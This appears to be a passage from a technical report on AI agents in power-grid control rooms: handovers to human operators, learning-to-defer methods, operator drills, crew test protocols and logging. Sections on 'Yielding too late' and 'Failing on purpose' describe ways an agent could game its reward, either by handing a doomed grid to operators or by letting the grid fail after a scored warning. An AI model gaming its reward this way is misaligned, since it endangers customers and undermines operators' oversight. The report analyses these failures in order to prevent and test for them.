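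North American rules give people authority over the grid, the slower of the two test cases, and barely mention the technology. NERC's reliability standards, which are mandatory in the United States and much of Canada, require a transmission company to keep its area reliable by acting itself or by issuing operating instructions, which NERC defines as commands by operating personnel. An agent could draft an instruction, but a person has to give it. Power stations and neighbouring companies must then comply unless the action would be unsafe, unlawful or physically impossible. Companies must also staff their real-time desks with certified operators, who have at most 30 minutes to end a violation of the most critical operating limits.

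Remedial action schemes detect predetermined conditions on the grid and respond automatically, for example by disconnecting a generator. The regional reliability coordinator reviews each scheme before it goes into service. A learned agent fits this category badly, because nobody can list in advance all the conditions in which it will act. A reviewer could more easily approve a fixed safety layer or a fallback controller, because an engineer can write down its triggers and responses.

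## Training and testing handovers

Engineers can set the handover rule by hand, or they can let the agent learn when to yield by making yielding one of its actions and attaching a penalty to it. An agent trained this way can account for how well the operator would do, whereas a fixed uncertainty threshold cannot. But it needs a realistic simulated operator to train with, and crews have to practise with the trained agent and test it before a plant relies on it.

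### Learning to defer

Learning to defer is a method for training a model that either decides a case or passes it to a person. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, train a classifier that makes the decision together with a rejector that chooses between the classifier and the person. In control room terms, training minimises the average of this cost:

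if the agent acts: agent's loss

if the agent yields: operator's loss + c

Here *c* is the cost of interrupting the operator. If the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, the best rule is to yield when

P(operator is right) − c ≥ P(agent is right)

Both probabilities apply to the case at hand. In the table below, which uses invented figures, a failure costs €500,000 and an interruption costs €5,000.

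| Situation | Agent fails | Operator fails | Expected cost if the agent acts | Expected cost if it yields | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet room | 10% | 4% | €50,000 | €25,000 | Yield |
| Same problem in an alarm flood | 10% | 15% | €50,000 | €80,000 | Act |
| Alarm flood, grid unlike the training | 30% | 15% | €150,000 | €80,000 | Yield |

The agent is equally uncertain in the first two rows, so a threshold on its uncertainty would give the same choice for both. But the right choice differs because the operator performs worse in a flood.

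Training the two parts together could make a grid agent worse at the problems operators handle well. Mozannar and Sontag give an example in which a simple classifier can't handle two groups of cases at once, so it does best by specialising in the group where the expert is weak. Specialising this way is efficient while an operator is available, but the agent would be a poor substitute if nobody answered.

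An agent can also keep control and ask the operator a question instead of acting or yielding. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes this option, clarification, from yielding. An operator can answer a question such as "Is the crew still working near line 9?" in a few seconds, and the answer may make a handover unnecessary.

### Yielding now or one step later

A grid agent decides again every five minutes, and a bad early action can remove options that the operator would have needed. Joshi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2021), in *Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty*, therefore compare yielding now with letting the agent act once and reconsidering at the next step. Their agent yields when

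P( V(act now) < V(yield now) − c ) > τ

*V* is the expected total of future rewards, including the effect of any later handovers, and τ is a probability that the designers choose. The method samples many models of how the patient, or here the grid, might behave, and works backwards from the last step in each. The probability that yielding now is better is the share of these models in which it is.

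Suppose an agent has a 30% chance of failing to clear an overload. If it yields at once, the operator fails 5% of the time. If it first tries for another five minutes, 70% of the overloads disappear, but an operator who receives one of the others has little time left and fails 40% of the time. With the same costs as before:

yield now: 0.05 × €500,000 + €5,000 = €30,000

try first: 0.3 × (0.40 × €500,000 + €5,000) = €61,500

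never yield: 0.3 × €500,000 = €150,000

Yielding now is the best choice, even though the agent would probably have coped. Trying first is better if the operator's failure rate after the delay is below 19%, which might be the case with an hour to spare. The decision depends mostly on how fast the operator's chances of success fall as time runs out, and the agent can't learn that from the grid alone.

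### Simulating the operator

Reinforcement learning needs thousands of handovers, far more than real crews could perform, so the agent has to practise on a simulated operator. A minimal model gives the operator a response time and an error rate:

P(failure) = P(late) + (1 − P(late)) × P(wrong remedy)

In a quiet room, an operator who is late in 1% of handovers and picks a wrong remedy in 3% fails in about 4%. If an alarm flood raises those rates to 10% and 6%, the operator fails in about 15%. The first table uses these rates. In the case in its second row, an agent trained on an operator who always performs as if the room were quiet would hand over control at an expected cost of €80,000, when acting itself would have cost €50,000.

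Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, trained a model with a simulated person whose accuracy changes with workload. In one example curve, accuracy starts at 90%, rises to 100% as the person warms up, then falls towards 70% as cases accumulate. Every case the model passes on adds to the workload, so it has to account for how a handover now will affect the next one. The model outperformed earlier methods at every level of human involvement, and it also worked with fatigue patterns that were not in its training.

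The people in these tests were all simulated, and the tasks were sorting images. The curve represents fatigue over a session, not time pressure. For a control room, engineers could replace the count of past cases with the number of alarms in the last ten minutes, the time since the operator last took an action, and the time left before the deadline. They would have to get the numbers from drills with real crews. Because those numbers will be rough, the agent should train with many different simulated operators, including slow ones.

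The simulated operator may also fail to take over at all. Banik and Hovakimyan (2026), in *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams*, include the probability *p* that a person overrides the automation without being asked. Let *D* be the future cost that human control would save, *h* the cost of taking over and *a* the cost of a request from the agent. The expected gains are

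operator overrides unasked: p × D − h

agent asks and the operator takes over: D − h − a

Suppose *D* is 20, *h* is 6 and *a* is 1. If an attentive operator steps in 90% of the time, the gain is 12 without a request and 13 with one, so the request adds little. If a tired or overly trusting operator steps in only 30% of the time, the gain is 0 without a request and still 13 with one. An agent should therefore ask sooner when the operator has been passive for a long time. Banik and Hovakimyan tested their method on a simulated drone that had to hold its altitude, and left measuring *p* in real operators to future work. They also assume that a request always succeeds, which is doubtful during an alarm flood.

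### Yielding too late or too often

An agent may learn to hand over control too late if its simulated operator is faster than real operators. It may also learn this if scoring stops at the handover, because it can then avoid the penalty for a blackout by handing over a doomed grid a minute before it collapses. Scoring should therefore continue until the disturbance is over, whoever is in control.

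If the simulated operator gets much worse under stress, training on this objective leads the agent to keep control in the worst disturbances, when its estimate of its own abilities is least reliable. Designers can override the learned rule in these disturbances, for example by having high epistemic uncertainty always trigger the fallback controller, whatever the agent predicts about the operator.

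Yielding too often is easier to limit. Zhang and colleagues set a lower and an upper bound on the share of cases that go to the person, and add a training penalty that grows while the share is outside them. In a control room, the lower bound would also give operators regular practice. But the bounds apply to the average, so an agent that yields twice a shift on average could still yield ten times on one stormy night.

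The penalty for yielding should also rise when the operator is busy. *To Defer or Not to Defer* (2026) models experts with limited capacity, where the penalty for passing them a case depends on how many cases are already waiting. Agents that share one operator would need access to the same queue.

### Failing on purpose

A reward for good warnings can make failure attractive. In the 2021 grid competition, failing exactly 35 minutes after a correct warning earned as many warning points (100) as surviving the week, and an unwarned failure cost 200. Suppose an agent has just given such a warning and has a probability *q* of failing later without a valid one. Its expected warning score is

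fail on schedule: 100

keep going: 100 × (1 − q) − 200 × q = 100 − 300q

On the warning score alone, the agent never gains by keeping the grid running. If *q* is 50%, failing on schedule earns 150 more warning points, or 45 points of the total score. The operating score counts for 70% of the total and rewards keeping the grid running, but presumably less near the end of the week, when a blackout has little time left to add costs.

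RTE's later warning reward has a similar flaw. When an agent warns about a line and the attacker then disconnects it, the agent gains 2 points if the grid fails within the hour but loses 1 point if the grid survives.

The two best agents in 2021 had little opportunity to learn to fail deliberately. Both used actions that the winner of the 2020 competition had learned, before anyone scored warnings, and mostly relied on rules to decide when to warn. Marot and colleagues saw no deliberate failures that year and call this reassuring, but an agent that learns its actions and warnings together from one score might behave differently.

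To test whether the reward for warnings affects how an agent acts, engineers can copy the simulation at the moment of a warning and run it many times with the same weather and attacks. They tell the agent in half of the runs that its warning counted and in the other half that it didn't. If the agent fails more often when told its warning counted, the reward is affecting its actions. A simple way to prevent this is to first train the part that acts, freeze it, and then train the part that warns.

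### Joint drills

Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, trains grid operators in a simulated control room. *Operator Training and Human Factors in the EIOC* (Fallon, 2026) describes sessions with four utilities in which the trainer asked questions during the simulation and rated each operator's situation awareness from 1 to 5. Because operators went straight from what they noticed to what they would do about it, the assessment also had to cover their plans and backup plans. Alarms also caused difficulty, particularly for operators who rotate between workstations.

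PNNL's current 12-hour course teaches critical thinking, and researchers plan to record which displays an operator opens after an event and compare them with the best sequence:

content accuracy = steps in both ÷ (steps in both + extra steps + missing steps)

order accuracy = longest run of shared steps in the right order ÷ steps in both

Suppose the best sequence is alarm list, grid diagram, voltages, generation, and the operator opens alarm list, voltages, grid diagram, weather. The sequences share three steps, and the operator adds one and misses one, so the content accuracy is 3 ÷ 5 = 0.6. The longest run of shared steps in the right order, allowing gaps, has two steps, so the order accuracy is 2 ÷ 3 ≈ 0.67. Trainers could use these scores to see where orienting goes wrong. But an operator who faces a new kind of failure may have good reasons to leave the standard sequence, and the Berlin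 experiments showed that people can open a reading without taking it in.

The laboratory also teaches operators about AI. In one exercise, they sort and annotate a model's correct and incorrect classifications to learn where it tends to go wrong. This prepares them well for a drill, but they also need to experience the agent failing while they are busy with something else.

To rehearse unannounced failures, the trainer needs an agent that goes wrong in a believable way. *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos, 2025) provides programs that can cause this by altering the measurements an agent receives without changing the simulated grid. One deletes or distorts a random measurement, on average for half an hour. Another changes each value by up to 10% in whatever direction makes the agent's best action look worse, and a third has been trained to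 choose when and how to interfere. In a drill, the operator's own displays could stay correct, so an attentive operator could see that the agent's actions no longer make sense. On some days, trainers should corrupt the operator's displays as well as the agent's measurements, because a real sensor fault affects both.

If every drill contains a failure, crews will learn to expect one and take over as soon as the agent does something unusual. Most sessions should therefore be uneventful, and in some the agent should do something unusual but correct.

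In a drill for handovers during an alarm flood, the crew practises dividing the work, so that one operator deals with the agent's warning while another handles the alarms. Trainers can watch for the errors that Amazu and colleagues saw in the formaldehyde plant experiment: participants forgot to acknowledge critical alarms, skipped steps while following the adviser, and failed to call the supervisor when the procedure required it. Some also abandoned a correct remedy because they couldn't tell whether it was working. A drill should therefore continue until the plant has responded, so that operators learn how long to wait.

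Exercises should continue after the grid is safe so that the crew practises giving control back to the agent. Before doing so, the crew should have to check that the agent's measurements are sound again, enter any agreements made by telephone, and confirm which mode every device is in. Sometimes the trainer can leave the original fault in place, so that the right decision is to keep control.

The drills also supply data for the simulated operator. Each drill yields the response time, the remedy chosen and how busy the room was. A company that runs 100 drills a year would soon have better figures than student experiments can provide.

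### Existing ways to test

The AI4REALNET project has the most developed protocol for testing learned agents in control rooms. According to CORDIS, it includes 62 indicators, 12 scenarios, programs that simulate faults and cyberattacks, and procedures for measuring operators' workload, trust and experience. CORDIS's list of project reports includes finding the best balance between AI and human among the project's aims. The project's *Evaluation and test protocols* divides the work into two validation campaigns.

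The results published so far concern the agents. Tjhay and colleagues ran an existing grid agent on a simulated grid of 14 substations for 35 episodes of up to 28 days. Under random faults, the agent usually kept the grid running for more than 90% of the normal survival time, although it took many more actions. Distortions of 10% had even less effect. When a program that had learned to interfere was active, survival time fell below 30% of normal.

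Tjhay and colleagues also found that, after its reward began to drop, the agent typically took more than 30 hours to reach its lowest point and about as long again to recover. These figures are useful for comparing agents, but they cover a much longer period than a handover, which is over within minutes. Tjhay and colleagues leave setting the pass marks to future work with the people who would have to decide whether an agent is safe to use.

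*A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (2026) later used the project's benchmark to test a controller in week-long runs on a grid of 118 substations, also without human operators. Researchers who want more varied conditions can use Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues' *RL2Grid* (2025), a set of 39 simulated tasks that they designed with grid operators. Many of the tasks include planned maintenance and random line failures. The AI4REALNET project runs until March 2027. Its report for the year to September 2025 describes the procedures for testing with people but gives no results from those tests.

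Air traffic control research offers one way to include human judgement in testing. In *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) put agents through the regulator-certified simulator assessments that trainee controllers must pass, and had expert instructors help judge them. According to *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026), this assessment covers safety, planning, coordination and interpretability. Coordination includes how clearly an agent hands over, but this appears to mean passing aircraft to the next sector, not passing control to a person. Grid companies already have certified operators and experienced trainers, so they could set up a similar assessment.

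The most relevant method for testing people and equipment together is integrated system validation, which is used in nuclear power. NUREG-0711, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guide for reviewing control room designs, describes the method. Trained crews work through realistic scenarios in a simulator that reproduces the finished control room, with its actual displays, procedures and staffing. The scenarios sample normal operation, accidents, and failures of the automation and displays. The designers set acceptance criteria beforehand and separate the measures that determine whether the design passes from those that only help explain the result. If a crew fails, the designers have to find out why, correct the problem and test again.

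This method fits handovers well because it evaluates the whole arrangement, whereas a robustness score covers only the agent. However, it assumes a finished design, and a learned agent may change every few months.

### A test for one control room

The test proposed here injects faults, as in the grid research, and uses whole crews, as in the nuclear method. It is for a closed-loop agent that controls the topology of one region. Twelve crews each go through five handovers, for a total of 60.

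| Scenario | What happens |
|---|---|
| Timely warning | A line overloads in a quiet room, and the agent warns 12 minutes before the relay acts |
| Warning in a flood | The lead time is the same, but 40 alarms have already arrived |
| Misleading warning | The agent warns in time but names the wrong area |
| Silent failure | False measurements lead the agent to split the wrong substation, and it gives no warning |
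| Return of control | After a manual recovery, the crew gives control back while a line has to stay lightly loaded for a repair team |

Each run starts with about 90 minutes in which nothing needs attention, so the crew has time to drift out of the loop. Crews don't know which runs contain a failure, and two extra runs contain an agent that behaves oddly but correctly.

Every crew also faces matched versions of the first four disturbances without the agent, using the tools the crew had before the agent was introduced. Crews would fail to control some disturbances with or without the agent, and only this comparison can show whether the agent made them harder to control. Half of the crews start with the agent and half without it, to balance the effect of practice. The programme would take each crew about three shifts.

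| Measure | Needed to pass |
|---|---|
| Outcome | In all 60 handovers, the grid is within its limits before the deadline and no customer loses power |
| Time to spare | At least two minutes in 54 of the 60 |
| Who is in control | Every operator answers correctly when asked right after the run |
| Needless takeovers | Crews leave the agent in control in at least 20 of the 24 runs in which it is odd but correct |
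| Comparison | With the agent, crews take on average no more than two minutes longer than without it |

These pass marks are suggestions that a company would have to adapt to its own deadlines. Most importantly, it should write them down before the first run. Awareness questions, workload ratings and PNNL's display scores should be used to help explain the result, not to decide it. The company should also do a small trial run before the main test. In the formaldehyde plant experiment, a trial run revealed problems with the screens that the researchers could fix before the main study.

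### What 60 successful handovers can prove

Suppose all 60 handovers succeed. If each one has the same true failure rate and they are independent, the highest rate that is still consistent with this result at 95% confidence is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

where *n* is the number of handovers.

| Handovers without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 12 | 22% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
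| 2,995 | 0.1% |

Even if every handover in the proposed test succeeded, the true failure rate could therefore still be one in 20. Each scenario has only 12 runs, as in the first row, so the test could miss a handover failure rate of one in five in a single scenario, such as silent failures.

The true limit is probably higher, because the 60 handovers come from only 12 crews and a weak crew is likely to perform poorly each time. A common correction divides the number of handovers by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where *m* is the number of handovers per crew and *r* is the correlation between results within a crew. With five handovers per crew and a correlation of 0.25, the 60 count as only 30, and the limit rises to 9.5%. Testing more crews with fewer handovers each would provide better evidence, but training them would cost more.

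Good designs can also fail this requirement. A design with a true failure rate of 1% has only a 55% chance of completing 60 handovers without a failure. A company may then be tempted to repeat the test unchanged until the design passes. A design with a 5% failure rate has about a 4.6% chance of passing on one attempt, but a 13% chance of passing at least once in three. A failed test should lead to a correction, and the company should report every attempt.

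Measuring handover times gives more information than only counting successes and failures in the same runs. A handover that finishes with ten seconds to spare counts as a success, but it is a clear sign that the next one could fail. Failures are also too rare to allow a comparison with the old tools, so the comparison has to use times. If the difference between the two conditions varies from crew to crew with a standard deviation of 3 minutes, testing 12 crews is enough to estimate the average difference to within about 1.9 minutes.

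Most of the missing evidence has to come from simulation without people. Engineers can run the agent through thousands of disturbances to measure how much lead time it gives, then use the crews to measure how much they need. The combined estimate depends on the simulator's accuracy and can miss problems in how the crew and the agent interact. Even these larger tests may not detect small improvements. In *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control*, the gain from a learned component that proposed actions was too small for the evaluation set to detect.

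### Logs and retraining

Real operation continues the test. For every handover, the software should record:

- the version of the agent, its warning threshold and its uncertainty over the preceding hours
- the measurements it received and the actions it considered
- the time of the warning, the reason it gave and the predicted deadline
- the number of alarms in the ten minutes before and after
- the operator's first action and the remedy, with the time of each
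- who or what was in control at every moment, including any fallback controller
- the return of control and the information that the operator passed on

The log should record what operators do, as well as which messages they acknowledge. Amazu and colleagues found that participants often overlooked the button for acknowledging the adviser's suggestions, so a log of clicks would not have shown reliably which suggestions they had seen. The log should also include cases in which no warning came, such as an overload that the agent missed or an operator who stepped in unasked. Without these cases, the company can count false warnings but not missed ones. Operators may worry that managers will use the records against them, so it is better to analyse the records by crew or situation than by name.

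A control room with 20 handovers a year would need three years to double the evidence from the test. It can check other things much sooner, such as whether real operators respond more slowly than the simulated one did in training. If they do, the agent is probably yielding too late, and engineers can correct the model before anything fails.

Once an agent is retrained, its earlier record of 60 successes proves little about the new version. But a full test with crews after every change would be impractical. According to Bessa, AINETUS, the AI4REALNET project's open-source assistant, is scheduled for a new release every six months. At that rate, tests with 12 crews would take about 72 crew shifts a year. The amount of testing should therefore depend on what has changed.

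| Change | Test before use |
|---|---|
| Wording or layout of warnings | A few crews in the flood scenario |
| Warning threshold | Thousands of simulated disturbances, then crews if lead times get shorter or warnings more frequent |
| Retraining with the same actions and displays | The same simulations and a replay of recorded situations, then a few crews if the agent's choices differ noticeably |
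| New actions, a new part of the grid, a different fallback controller, or a move from advice to closed-loop control | The full test |

Small changes can add up, so a company should also repeat the full test after a fixed period, perhaps two years, and whenever the grid or the staffing changes a lot, even if the agent stays the same.

Tests should run on the installed system, with the data feeds it will use in operation. *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* reports a mismatch between local tests and the competition's platform. In the local tests, the controller used the current topology to recalculate how each line would respond to a change. On the platform, the same code used a copy of the grid that the platform did not update. Enlit World's *AI-powered grid assistant goes open source* describes a use of AINETUS in the move from simulation to a real grid,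 where the assistant has to alert the operator when gaps in the data rule out full autonomy. A crew test can include that case by cutting a data feed in the middle of a quiet shift.
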